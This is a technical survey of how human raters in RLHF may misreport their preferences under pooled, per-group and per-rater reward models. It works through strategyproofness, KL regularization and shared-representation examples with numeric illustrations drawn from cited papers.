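# How personalized and pluralistic reward models change raters' incentives to misreport

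## How raters' answers become one reward model or many

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, mostly large language models, on people's judgments of the systems' responses. A developer shows raters pairs of responses, records which one each rater prefers, and adjusts the system to produce more of what raters liked. Raters disagree, and the standard method merges all their answers into one signal. A rater who understands this has a reason to answer falsely, because a false answer can pull the shared system toward what that rater wants. Several research groups now propose modeling the preferences of each rater or group of raters separately. This might remove the reason to answer falsely, or raters might still have one because they want to influence the parts of the system they share.

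### From comparisons to a policy

In a pairwise comparison, a rater reads a prompt and two responses, *a* and *b*, and picks the better one. People are not perfectly consistent, so the training procedure needs a formula that links a hidden preference to a noisy choice. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry–Luce (BTL) model. It supposes that the rater attaches a number *r*, the reward, to each response, and that the chance of picking *a* over *b* is

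$$P(a \text{ over } b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}}$$

How often the rater picks *a* depends only on the gap between the two rewards. The rater picks *a* half the time if the rewards are equal, about 73% of the time if *a*'s reward is higher by 1, and about 95% of the time if it is higher by 3.

A reward model is a learned function, in practice a neural network, that takes a prompt and a response and returns such a number. Training searches for the rewards under which, according to the formula, the recorded choices would have been most probable. The finished reward model can score responses that no rater has seen. A second stage of training then adjusts the policy, the rule by which the system chooses its responses, so that its responses score higher. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, describe these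 two stages as the normal form of RLHF. They also note a shortcut, direct preference optimization, which adjusts the policy straight from the comparisons without building a separate reward model. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that both routes compress many people's conflicting judgments into one trained system, so both amount to a voting procedure, even if the designers did not intend one.

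### Why a pooled model rewards exaggeration

An ordinary reward model receives the prompt and the response but not the identity of the rater. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects raters' answers but isn't given to the model. They imagine a company whose chatbot advises high school students on college admissions and learns from its customers' feedback. Most of the customers come from high-income families and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grant less, which benefits the majority a little but greatly harms the students who need the grant.

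Averaging raters' reports can give them a reason to misreport. Suppose three raters, Ana, Ben and Carla, each have an ideal setting for how blunt the system should be. Ana wants 0.2, Ben wants 0.4 and Carla wants 0.9. The system uses the average of their reports, which is 0.5. If Carla reports 1.5 instead of 0.9, the average becomes 0.7, which is closer to what she wants. A report of 2.1 would give her exactly 0.9. Ana has a similar reason to report less than 0.2, and if both exaggerate, the result depends on how much each does.

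Capping the scale limits how far a rater can move the average by exaggerating, but doesn't prevent it. If Carla can report at most 1, she moves the average only from 0.5 to about 0.53. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, describe the same behavior in online ratings, where a user scores something 0 or 10 to pull the overall rating toward their true, less extreme opinion.

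The averaging example is a simplification, since raters in RLHF mostly pick between two responses and never report a number. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when data are plentiful and every pair of responses is equally likely to come up, the pooled BTL fit ranks responses by their average rate of winning against the alternatives, a voting rule known as the Borda count. Borda count is open to a different form of exaggeration. Suppose there are four responses, W, X, Y and Z. Ana and Ben both rank them in that order, while Carla puts X first, then W, Y and Z. If all three judge every pair honestly, W wins 8 of its 9 comparisons and X wins 7, so the reward model scores W highest. If Carla instead claims falsely that Y and Z are both better than W, W drops to 6 wins while X still has 7, so X scores highest. Only two of Carla's six answers were false, and neither was about X.

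Raters can also exaggerate within the BTL formula by choosing their preferred option too often. A rater who mildly prefers *a*, with a reward gap of 1, would honestly choose it about 73% of the time across many similar pairs. If she chooses it 95% of the time, any procedure that fits a BTL reward function to her answers will estimate the gap as about 3. A system that fits such a function for each rater and then averages them has the same problem as with Carla's report of 1.5.

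### Misreporting and strategyproofness

In this literature, a rater misreports when she gives judgments that differ from her true preferences in order to change the outcome. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives each rater *i* a list of weights, $\theta_i$, and defines her reward for a response as the weighted sum of the response's features. An honest rater's choices follow the BTL formula with her true weights. A misreporting rater chooses as though she had other weights, $\tilde\theta_i$, and uses the same false weights in every comparison. The paper uses this definition because, if raters could flip single answers after the fact, it would be hard to tell manipulation from a rater correcting a choice that had gone wrong by chance.

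Write $J_i(\pi)$ for the average reward, by her true weights, that rater *i* gets from a policy $\pi$. Write $\pi(D_i, D_{-i})$ for the policy that training produces from her answers $D_i$ and everyone else's answers $D_{-i}$. A training procedure is strategyproof if, for every rater, every false set of weights and every possible set of answers from the others,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[J_i(\pi(D_i^{\text{true}}, D_{-i}))\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[J_i(\pi(D_i^{\text{false}}, D_{-i}))\big]$$

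where the expectation averages over the randomness in her own choices. In words, no rater can ever gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. The procedure is approximately strategyproof if the right-hand side can exceed the left by no more than a stated small amount, $\varepsilon$. The average of $J_i$ over all raters is the social welfare of the policy, and it is the usual yardstick for what a protection against lying costs.

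A rule that takes the median of the three reports instead of the average passes this test. The median is Ben's 0.4, and it stays there whether Carla reports 0.9, 1.5 or 50. If she reports less than 0.4, she pulls the result away from her own ideal. According to *Aggregation*, a Stanford textbook chapter on combining preferences, median rules are strategyproof when preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each person has one ideal point on an ordered line and likes outcomes less the further they fall from it.

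The result also depends on the assumption about what raters want. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that a rater cares about the final policy. Hao and Duan instead assume that a rater wants as much influence as possible over the system's decisions across many rounds of training. Under that assumption, they find that taking the median no longer gives raters an incentive to answer truthfully, because they do better by guessing where the median will fall and reporting that.

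Strategic answers also differ from the mistakes of tired or careless raters, which have no aim, and from sabotage, which is meant to make the system behave badly whether or not that suits the saboteur's own tastes. This matters because defenses against sabotage commonly assume that only some of the data is corrupt, whereas every rater in a pool may have a motive to exaggerate at once.

### Three ways to keep raters apart

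The most direct alternative to pooling is to train a separate reward model for each rater and a policy on each model. If Ana's, Ben's and Carla's models had nothing in common, Carla would get a system set at 0.9 by reporting 0.9, and reporting 1.5 would only get her a system that was too blunt for her. But one person rarely supplies enough comparisons to train a neural network, so designers let raters share most of the network. In the version that Park and colleagues analyze, an existing language model first turns each response into a long list of numbers. A learned function, fitted to all raters' answers together, then compresses that list into a much shorter one, the shared representation. Each rater has only a short vector of weights of their own. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* has a variant that drops the common representation and instead has the raters'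 models share a small set of adjustments to the network's parameters.

A designer with still less data per person can fit one reward model per group. Raters may declare their groups, such as a profession or a country, or an algorithm may infer them by clustering similar answers. Park and colleagues analyze the clustered form and describe the choice between designs as a bias-variance tradeoff. A model for fewer people fits those people better, but it has fewer answers to learn from and so makes larger random errors. Raters who share a group's model can still gain by misreporting. If Ana and Ben form one group and Carla another, and each group's answers are averaged, Carla gets her 0.9 and has no reason to misreport. Ana and Ben get 0.3, but Ana can lower that to her 0.2 by reporting 0, or Ben can raise it to his 0.4 by reporting 0.6.

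The remaining design fits a model to each rater, then uses a formula called the aggregation rule to combine the models into a single policy for everybody. Park and colleagues present it as the option for developers who want to keep one model, as is current practice, while taking disagreement seriously. If the rule is an average, Carla has the same incentive as under plain pooling, despite the separate models. An and Du argue more generally that pluralistic methods change whose preferences are aggregated but do not by themselves fix the faults of aggregation. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that every strategyproof procedure must, in the worst case, fall well short of the best achievable social welfare, so no rule is perfect.

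### Where a report can act

A rater's answers can therefore influence the result through her own parameters, the shared representation, the assignment of raters to groups, and the aggregation rule. Which of these exist depends on the design.

| Where the report acts | A model per rater | A model per group | Per-rater models combined into one policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rater's own parameters | Yes, and they shape only her own system | No, the group holds the parameters | Yes, and they reach everyone through the rule |
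| The shared representation | Yes, if raters' answers train it jointly | Yes, if groups' answers train it jointly | Yes, if raters' answers train it jointly |
| The assignment to a group | No | Yes | No |
| The aggregation rule | No | Yes, inside each group | Yes |

A design can close off some of these routes. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the features of a response are fixed and known, so no rater's answers can alter them, and their analysis of lying covers only the aggregation rule. Park and colleagues learn the representation from all raters, so one rater's answers can affect another's model even when each has a private set of weights. However, a single rater among thousands may shift a jointly trained representation very little, and she would have to guess which shift would help her.

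### Raters who use the system and raters who do not

The argument that per-rater models encourage honesty assumes that a rater who answers truthfully will get a model that serves her. This gives her a reason to be honest only if she will use the system. Much of the data behind current chatbots comes from paid annotators. Gârbacea (2026), in the position paper *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, compares a few thousand raters with billions of users, and on those figures almost no user is a rater. A reward model fitted to a paid annotator's tastes may stand in for users who resemble her, or the developer may fold it into a policy for everyone. She doesn't use the result in either case, so the prospect of a badly fitting model gives her no reason to answer honestly.

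Such raters want different things. The Stanford chapter separates private preferences, which concern only a person's own experience, from "nosy" preferences, which concern what other people receive, such as a wish that nobody be shown instructions for building a bomb. A paid rater with purely private preferences has no stake in any policy, so she has no strategic reason to lie, but she also has no reason beyond her pay and conscience to answer with care. A paid rater with strong views on what other people should read does have a stake, and can act on it only through models that serve others. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe something like this when they discuss labelers who misreport systematically to reinforce narratives they favor. A rater who uses the system can also have nosy preferences, and then a well-fitted model of her own does not fully satisfy her.

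Theoretical papers often ignore the difference between raters and users. Park and colleagues write of "human labelers (or users)" as one population. The raters in the college admissions example are the company's own customers, and Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the raters are representative of the people the system is for. Hao and Duan distinguish the two. Their labelers judge responses, and customers' later experience shows which response was better. An incentive result proved for raters who receive the policy needs a separate argument before it applies to contractors who never see the product again.

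### Personalization in 2025 and 2026

Ordinary users mostly encounter personalization as memory, where the system stores facts about a person and past conversations and consults them later. According to *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), commercial systems including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude have adopted memory rapidly. Memory changes what the model reads about a user before it answers but requires no reward model for that user, so its spread does not show whether any large developer trains per-user reward models.

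*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) sorts personalization methods into prompting, retrieval of a user's past data, and personalized alignment, which includes personalized reward models. Gârbacea lists numerical profiles of each user, small per-user adjustments to a network's parameters, and reward models that split into a universal part and a personal part. She adds that methods that only place information in the model's context look more attractive when storing parameters for every user is infeasible.

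Some recent work avoids per-user training. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) has a language model write a plain-language prompt from a user's earlier preferences, which a general reward model then reads when it scores responses. The paper reports a gain of up to 4.93% over other personalized reward models on a personalized subset of Chatbot Arena, a collection of users' votes between chatbots. *Synthetic Interaction Data for Scalable Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) leaves the deployed model unchanged and trains a component that rewrites each user's requests to match inferred preferences. *PersRM-R1* (2025) does train a reward model, but needs only minimal input from each user.

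These methods differ in how much one person's data affects other people's systems. A prompt written from Carla's past choices affects only what Carla sees, unless the developer also trains the shared underlying model on her conversations.

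## Theory: a model that serves only its own rater

Suppose that Carla is the only rater whose answers shape a system and the only person who uses it. The developer fits a reward model to her answers and then trains the policy that scores highest on that model. Under these conditions, she cannot gain by misreporting. The proof depends on assumptions that often fail in real systems.

### Why honesty is safe in the simplest case

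Let $\Pi$ be the set of policies that the developer could train, $r$ Carla's true reward function, and $\hat r$ the one that her answers convey. Write $\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]$ for the average true reward of the responses that a policy $\pi$ produces. The developer picks $\pi(\hat r)$, the policy in $\Pi$ with the highest average *reported* reward. If Carla is honest, then $\hat r = r$, and

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi(r)}[r] \;=\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi(\hat r)}[r]$$

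The inequality holds because the policy she would get by misreporting is also in $\Pi$, and no policy in $\Pi$ is better than the best one. It does not include other raters' reports, so it holds whatever they report.

Economists call honesty a weakly dominant strategy here, meaning that no alternative ever does better, though some may do equally well. If Carla doubles every reward she reports, for example, the same response still ranks highest and she gets the same system. She therefore gains nothing by lying, but she has little reason to report her rewards exactly.

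The proof assumes that Carla's policy depends only on her report and that the developer maximizes only the reported reward. It also assumes that her answers convey her reward function precisely, that the reward model is rich enough to represent it, and that she cares only about the responses she receives. In their analysis of per-rater models, Park and colleagues also assume that the reward model is rich enough, and that each answer follows the rater's true preferences. They consider strategic raters only when combining raters into one policy. Their guarantees for personalization therefore assume honest data and do not show that raters would provide it.

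### Staying close to a reference model

Developers rarely maximize the learned reward alone. They start from a pretrained model, the reference, and penalize the policy for moving away from it. *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (2025) gives the usual reasons: the penalty helps to prevent reward hacking, where the policy finds responses that score well without being good, and it preserves the model's competence with language. The penalty is normally the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, multiplied by a number $\beta$. The developer then maximizes

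$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

and the solution gives each response *y* a probability proportional to

$$\pi_0(y)\, e^{\hat r(y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ is its probability under the reference. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy near the reference, and a small one lets the reward dominate.

Suppose the reference produces two responses equally often, $\beta = 1$, and Carla values the better one at 1 and the worse one at 0. If she reports honestly, the policy gives her the better response with probability $e/(e+1)$, or about 0.73, which is also her average reward. If she reports a gap of 3, both rise to about 0.95. She gains by exaggerating even though no other rater is involved, and she would gain more by reporting a still larger gap.

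Since $\pi_0(y)\,e^{\hat r(y)/\beta}$ equals $e^{(\hat r(y) + \beta \ln \pi_0(y))/\beta}$, the reference enters the calculation exactly as an extra rater would, one who never changes her report and who favors whatever the pretrained model already tended to produce. Carla exaggerates to offset this fixed term, just as she would exaggerate to offset Ana's and Ben's reports in a pool.

Her possible gain from misreporting is limited because the honest policy already has the best balance of reward and penalty, so another policy can give her more reward only by incurring more penalty. If the reference gives her favorite response probability *p*, no misreport can gain her more than $\beta \ln(1/p)$. In the two-response case the true maximum is smaller, about $0.28\beta$ whatever her real reward gap. Per-rater training with a small $\beta$ is therefore approximately strategyproof. But the bound is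 weak when the pretrained model almost never produces her favorite response. For a response with a one-in-a-million chance, the bound is nearly $14\beta$.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, proved a more general version for several groups who share one model. Their result covers a broad family of penalties, including KL. It assumes that rewards are non-negative and on a common scale, and that training never drives any response's probability to zero. When nobody pays for the service, a group that prefers some responses to others and gives even its least favorite a positive reward can always do strictly better by understating that reward, whatever the other groups report. This includes the case where the others report that they like every response equally. Their reports then don't affect the model, so the group is in effect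 alone with the reference model.

Limiting the scale of reports doesn't solve the problem. Park and colleagues cap the size of each rater's weights, which stops a rater at the cap from inflating everything. But suppose reports must lie between 0 and 1, the reference produces three responses equally often, and Carla's true rewards for them are 1, 0.5 and 0. With $\beta = 1$, honesty gives her an average reward of 0.66. If she reports a reward of 0 for the middle response, her average rises to 0.68, because some of that response's probability moves to her favorite. In general, she gains by overstating her reward for any response she likes more than the policy's current average and understating it for any she likes less.

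All of this assumes that Carla cares only about the reward. She may also value closeness to the reference, perhaps because she suspects that a policy trained heavily on a few of her answers would write worse. If she values closeness at the rate $\beta$, the developer is maximizing what she wants and the original proof applies again. If she values it at another rate $\gamma$, her best report is her true reward multiplied by $\beta/\gamma$. A rater who cares a third as much about closeness as the developer does will triple her reported rewards, while one who cares more than the developer will understate them. Letting each rater set $\beta$ for her own system would remove this motive to misreport, which is possible only because the system serves no one else.

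*The Exponential Mechanism for Social Welfare* (Huang and Kannan, 2012) reaches a similar result using payments. It uses the same exponential formula to choose among outcomes that are equally likely by default, and derives a payment for each participant that makes honesty a dominant strategy. With a single participant, the payment is $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the default, so she pays according to how far her report moves the outcome probabilities. In the two-response example, an honest Carla gets an average reward of 0.73, pays 0.11 and keeps 0.62. If she reports a gap of 3, she gets 0.95, pays 0.50 and keeps only 0.45.

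### Few comparisons and cautious estimates

The proof also treats a report as a complete reward function, whereas Carla gives a limited number of noisy choices. The noise can hurt her even when the developer applies no penalty. Suppose she prefers short answers to long ones by a gap of 1. The developer shows her five pairs, each with one short and one long answer, and gives her whichever style wins more often. If she follows her true BTL probabilities, she picks the short answer 73% of the time, and long answers have about a 12% chance of winning. She can reduce that chance to zero by always picking the short answer. Kleine Buening and colleagues' definition counts this as misreporting, because she chooses as though her gap were much larger than it is. With 25 pairs, the chance that long answers win when she reports honestly falls below 1%, so she has less reason to misreport as she gives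 more answers.

Answering more consistently than she feels helps a rater only if she knows what she prefers. If she wavers because she can't tell which response is better, forcing consistency may fix the reward model on the wrong one. She must also keep her trade-offs intact. If she cares about accuracy but picks the short answer even when the long one is more accurate, she teaches the reward model to sacrifice accuracy for brevity. The distortion that helps her is to always choose the response she prefers on balance.

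A developer with few answers per person may also hedge by starting from a guess about the typical rater and moving away from it only as evidence builds up. Suppose the system starts from a bluntness of 0.5 and averages this with Carla's report. If she reports her true ideal of 0.9, she gets 0.7. If she reports 1.3, she gets 0.9. A rater whose ideal is already near 0.5 has almost nothing to gain from exaggerating, so the incentive is strongest for people with unusual tastes. Hedging is reasonable for the developer, since an extreme estimate based on a handful of answers is often a fluke, but Carla knows that her taste really is unusual.

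Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023), in *Recommending to Strategic Users*, found a similar pattern in a model of recommender systems. They assume that the provider and the user want exactly the same thing, so a conflict of interest can't cause any distortion. The provider announces a rule for turning consumption into recommendations. During a "cold start", it shows a new user a random mix of content and records what she consumes. It then applies the rule to recommend one type of content.

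The main example has three types of content: majority, mainstream and minority. Majority users like majority content, nearly always like mainstream content, and don't like minority content. Minority users nearly always like mainstream and minority content, and don't like majority content. Data are so scarce that most users consume nothing of any given type during the cold start. In the equilibrium described, the provider recommends minority content to users who have consumed some of it or have consumed nothing, and majority content to everyone else.

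An honest minority user who consumes a mainstream item but no minority item therefore gets majority content afterwards. With the paper's numbers, this happens about 20% of the time if users almost never dislike the types they favor. Since the later phase counts twice as much as the cold start, minority users do best by refusing all mainstream content, even though they enjoy it, and consuming every minority item, including the ones they don't enjoy. Majority users have no reason to distort their choices.

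Haupt and colleagues proved that this also happens outside the example. Honest consumption can't be an equilibrium once users care enough about the future, if the provider's best rule recommends at least two types of content, users are not indifferent between those types, and every user has some chance of liking and of disliking each type. They also proved that, in populations with two kinds of user, each user would be at least as well off if the others in her group behaved honestly, because their exaggeration gives the provider a stereotyped picture of what the group likes.

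In their example, a provider that recommends mainstream content to everyone would do almost as well, and nobody would have a reason to distort their data, since the provider would ignore it. Personalization creates the motive to misreport here, the opposite of what one would expect from the simple proof. But the example favors a single system because one type of content suits nearly everyone, whereas no bluntness setting suits both Ana and Carla. The provider would also have to know in advance that mainstream content is safe.

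Haupt and colleagues suggest relying more on explicit signals, such as a button for seeing less of something. A user can press a button to influence her feed without giving up content she enjoys, so they argue that a provider can use such data without correcting for strategic behavior. RLHF comparisons are also explicit signals, but the reference-model example shows that explicit signals can still be worth distorting. The only consequence for a rater who lies in a comparison is the effect on the trained system, whereas a user who distorts what she consumes also gives up some enjoyment.

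### Reward models that are too coarse

A per-rater model can also fail because it cannot represent the rater's taste, however many answers she gives. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023), in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, analyze a video platform that sorts films into horror and comedy and assumes that each user likes only horror, only comedy, or both. Apart from a small random share, it recommends films in proportion to its estimate of how likely the user is to click.

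To put numbers on their example, suppose a viewer likes 80 of the 100 films the platform labels horror and 10 of the 100 it labels comedy. If she clicks on everything she likes, the platform eventually concludes that she likes both categories and splits her feed evenly, so she likes 45% of what she sees. If she never clicks on a comedy, the platform treats her as a horror fan, and she likes about 80%. Cen and colleagues proved that when she likes a larger share of one category than of the other and the random share is small, honest clicking is best only if everything she likes is in one category.

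The platform earns more from her strategic clicks than it would from honest ones, since she clicks more often on a feed that suits her. But her record now makes it look as if she dislikes every comedy, and predictions based on it can fail if the platform changes its algorithm. A developer who stores per-rater answers and retrains with a new method has the same problem, because each rater tuned her exaggeration to the old method. Cen and colleagues also show that adding more detailed user types can lower the platform's earnings when users are strategic.

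Strategic users also act on what they believe about the algorithm, which may be wrong. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) describes a user who enjoys a cat video but fears that engaging with it will fill her feed with cats. If she thinks the platform tracks only likes, she watches the video without liking it, and if she thinks it tracks viewing time too, she may skip it. Two raters with identical tastes could therefore answer differently because they have different beliefs about how the model is trained, and a reward model fitted to their answers would represent them as having different tastes.

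*Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) argues that users mostly behave non-strategically, partly because their rationality is severely limited, and that clearer two-way communication about preferences would reduce any motive they have to act strategically. Surveys and experiments on whether people do act strategically are discussed later.

### Providers with aims of their own

The viewer in the film example wanted nearly the same thing as the platform, because she clicked only on films she liked. A provider may also want longer sessions, cheaper answers or more sales. Suppose it chooses the response with the highest sum of Carla's reported reward and its own benefit. A brief answer is worth 1 to Carla and nothing to the provider, while a rambling one is worth nothing to Carla and 2 to the provider. If she reports honestly, she gets the rambling answer, but she can get the brief one by reporting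 that it is worth 3 more to her than the rambling one. The provider's benefit affects which response she gets in the same way as the reference model did.

Content limits that apply to every user shrink the set $\Pi$, but the original proof still applies to the remaining policies, so Carla gets the best permitted policy by being honest. If the limits depend on her answers, she again has a reason to misreport. For example, a provider that applies stricter filters to users whose preferences look risky gives those users a reason to hide those preferences.

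Cen and colleagues call an algorithm trustworthy if it gives users no reason to behave strategically and guarantees them a stated minimum payoff. One of their two suggestions is to let users choose among several algorithms, and a per-rater setting for $\beta$ would be a simple case of that.

Carla could also switch to another provider. In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) modeled a market in which providers first commit to how their systems will converse, and each user then picks the one that serves her best. No provider needs to share any user's goals. For example, a drug manufacturer that sponsors a diagnostic assistant might want doctors to prescribe its products. The authors assume that each provider's interests divide into separate parts, one per user, and that each user's interests are roughly a weighted mix of several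 providers' parts, with no negative weights.

Under that condition, if providers can treat each user differently, then in every equilibrium each user does about as well as she would with a perfectly aligned provider that had only the information these providers have in common. If some user were doing badly, one of the providers could win her over with a better offer without changing anything for its other users.

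The guarantee can fail when each provider must offer one model to everybody. Collina and colleagues construct a case with two providers and two users. Each provider would like to inform one user but cares more about keeping the other uninformed. A public model that informs one user informs both, so both providers reveal nothing. They also tested the condition on survey data, treating demographic groups as users and language models as providers. Mixtures of the models' answers approximated each group's answers well, and the fit improved as they added models, although some groups remained harder to match. The models were not competing for users, so the test supports the assumption about preferences but not the prediction about markets.

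This result bears on misreporting only indirectly, because the providers in the main theorem already know what each user wants and no user reports anything. It suggests that competition could weaken the motive to misreport that comes from a provider's own aims. If one provider gives Carla rambling answers, a rival can gain by offering brief ones, and she no longer needs to exaggerate. Competition would help less when the motive comes from scarce data, since a rival starts out knowing no more about her.

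Collina and colleagues do include a report in one further result, about providers that must offer a single public model. A provider can use the first turn of a conversation to ask the user her type, and then follow the conversation plan that is best for that type. Declaring her true type is weakly best for her, because the provider built that plan to serve people like her as well as possible. This is the dominance argument again, but it needs the stricter assumption that each provider's interests are roughly a weighted mix of the users' own interests, again with no negative weights.

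### Caring about other people's systems

If every rater's system is fully separate, a rater's "nosy" preferences about what other people receive give her no new reason to misreport. Her reports can't change anyone else's system, so she still does best by getting her own system right.

Giving each rater a separate system can still leave everyone dissatisfied. Suppose Ana's ideal bluntness is 0.2, Carla's is 0.9, and each cares twice as much about the other's system as about her own. Each one's loss is the distance of her own system from her ideal, plus twice the distance of the other's system from that same ideal. If both report honestly, each has no loss from her own system and a loss of 1.4 from the other's. If Ana reports 0.9 and Carla reports 0.2, each has a loss of 0.7 from her own system and none from the other's, so both prefer the swap. This is a version of the economist Amartya Sen's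 liberal paradox, in which letting each person decide her own affairs can produce an outcome that everyone likes less than some alternative.

Whatever Carla does, Ana lowers her own loss by 0.7 if she switches back to reporting honestly, so the two will not reach the better outcome by acting separately. They would need an agreement and a way for each to check that the other was keeping it. Separate models therefore protect against a single rater who misreports, but two raters who trust each other could still gain by lying together.

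The proof fails more directly if what a rater wants from her own system depends on what others get from theirs. For example, a teacher may want her assistant to use the same terms as her students' assistants, whatever those terms are. She then has no fixed reward function to report, and her best answer changes with her students' answers.

Nosy preferences matter most when raters share part of the system, because a rater can then act on them. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* notes that users may answer preference questions falsely to change what other users see, or to help or hurt the people whose content the system recommends. Raters may also misreport to help other users. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) models a recommender that compresses everyone's ratings into a few dimensions and ignores small patterns. If all users rate honestly, majority users get their favorite items, but minority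 users get popular items they do not like, because the recommender has discarded the dimension that describes the minority's tastes. Majority users can correct this by giving high ratings to items the minority prefers, and under some conditions this raises social welfare and makes nobody worse off. This works only because the recommender learns from everyone's ratings together.

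## Theory: the parts of the model that raters share

Most per-rater reward models also have a part trained on all raters' answers, and a rater can gain by misreporting if her answers change that part in her favor. Whether her answers can do this depends mainly on how well the shared part can represent different tastes.

### One representation and many sets of weights

Write $\phi(y)$ for the *d* numbers that the language model in Park and colleagues' design produces for a response *y*, and $\psi$ for the shared representation that compresses them into *k* numbers. Rater *i*'s reward is then

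$$r_i(y) = \langle \psi(\phi(y)),\, \theta_i \rangle$$

where $\theta_i$ is her own list of *k* weights, and the angle brackets mean that matching entries are multiplied and the products added up. If *k* were 2 and the shared numbers measured brevity and humor, a rater with weights (1, 0) would care only about brevity. Learned representations rarely have such tidy meanings.

Training fits $\psi$ and every rater's weights jointly to maximize the probability of all raters' recorded choices, capping the length of each $\theta_i$ at *B*. To pick a policy for a rater, the procedure takes the reward functions that fit the answers almost as well as the best one and finds the policy with the largest worst-case improvement over a reference policy across those functions. This caution favors a rater who looks more decisive than she is, since large reported gaps stand out more clearly from the uncertainty.

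Suppose that *N* raters each judge $N_p$ pairs. Leaving out constants and a small regularization term, Park and colleagues proved that a rater's average reward falls short of the best policy's by at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{k \log \mathcal{N}}{N N_p} + \frac{k + \log N}{N_p}}$$

Here $\mathcal{N}$ counts how many meaningfully different sets of reward functions the design can represent. The left-hand fraction is the error in learning the common structure, which shrinks as raters give more answers in total. The right-hand fraction is the error in learning the rater's own weights, and only her own answers reduce it. The omitted constants are larger if the pairs raters saw had little in common with the responses the best policy would give.

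Sharing greatly reduces the number of weights the developer must estimate. With 1,000 raters, 4,000 features and no sharing, there are 4 million. If $\psi$ is a linear function that compresses the features into 10 numbers, there are about 50,000, made up of about 40,000 for $\psi$ and 10 for each rater. But Park and colleagues also proved that, in the worst case, no method can bring the shortfall below the order of $\sqrt{k/N_p}$, because the system can learn how to measure humor from other people's answers but not how much Carla likes it.

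The guarantee rests on four assumptions. Realizability requires that a single representation with *k* numbers can express every rater's true reward. Diversity requires that raters' tastes spread over all *k* directions, so that even the least popular direction gets a roughly equal share of their total weight. Formally, the squared *k*-th singular value of the matrix of true weights must be at least of order *N/k*. With 1,000 raters and two dimensions, one of them humor, this would fail if only three raters cared about humor. The two more technical assumptions are that representations that predict the same rewards are the same up to a rotation, and that there are enough sampled pairs to be typical. The guarantee also covers only raters who answer honestly.

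When a new user joins later, the developer freezes $\psi$ and fits only her *k* weights, and a bound of the same form holds for her. She cannot change the representation, so her answers affect only her own model. But if $\psi$ does not measure humor, none of her answers can give her a model that rewards it. Users greatly outnumber raters, so most people served by such a system would be in her position. A rater with strong views about what others should receive could therefore care a lot about what goes into $\psi$.

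### Too few dimensions for everyone's tastes

Suppose that Ana and Ben care only about brevity and Carla cares only about humor. If we write brevity first, Ana and Ben have the weights (1, 0) and Carla has (0, 1). The developer allows only one shared dimension, so each rater's fitted weights must be a multiple of a single shared direction *u* of length 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, let raters report their weights $x_i$ directly, and let the developer choose *u* and the multiples $c_i$ by least squares:

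$$\min_{u,\,c_1,c_2,c_3} \; \sum_i \lVert x_i - c_i u \rVert^2$$

The best multiple for each rater is $c_i = x_i \cdot u$, so the developer chooses the direction that maximizes $\sum_i (x_i \cdot u)^2$. If everyone is honest, the brevity direction scores 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, the humor direction scores 1, and every mixture scores in between, so the developer picks brevity. Carla's multiple is then 0, and her reward model gives every response the same score even though she described her taste accurately.

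If Carla reports (0, 1.5) instead, the humor direction scores 2.25 and brevity still scores 2, so the shared direction changes from brevity to humor. Carla's model now ranks responses by humor, as she wants, and Ana's and Ben's models become empty. The lie does Carla almost no harm because her model has the right direction and is wrong only in length. If the developer also penalizes distance from a reference model, the extra length may even help her.

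If *m* other raters all want brevity, Carla needs a report longer than $\sqrt{m}$ to flip the direction. That is more than 10 times her true length against 100 raters and more than 100 times against 10,000. If *g* raters share Carla's taste, each needs a report only slightly longer than $\sqrt{m/g}$, so 25 humor fans facing 100 brevity fans could flip the direction by each reporting slightly more than double their true weights.

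A cap of *B* on the length of reports blocks the flip when the number of honest opponents, *m*, is at least $B^2$. With a cap of 1, Carla can't outweigh two honest opponents, but she can still gain by pretending to agree with them in part. If she reports about (0.5, 0.87), the shared direction turns by 15 degrees, from (1, 0) to about (0.97, 0.26). Suppose that the policy can offer any mix of brevity and humor up to a total length of 1, and that if Carla's model is empty, she gets default responses with no humor on average. Her misreport then gets her 0.26 of humor instead of none. In general, the largest turn she can cause is half the angle whose sine is $B^2/m$. With a cap of 1 and 1,000 opponents, she gains only about 0.0005 of humor, so the procedure is approximately strategyproof for her in a large crowd.

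If Carla is honest, Ana and Ben have no reason to exaggerate, because they already get the direction they want. If she reports 1.5, either of them can restore it by reporting 1.2, since 1.2² + 1² is greater than 1.5². If exaggerating takes any effort, each would prefer that the other do it. Without a cap, the losing side can always report a larger number, so the reports never settle. With the same cap for everyone, all three may end up at the cap, and brevity wins, as it does when everyone is honest. The reports are then not a reliable measure of how strongly anyone feels.

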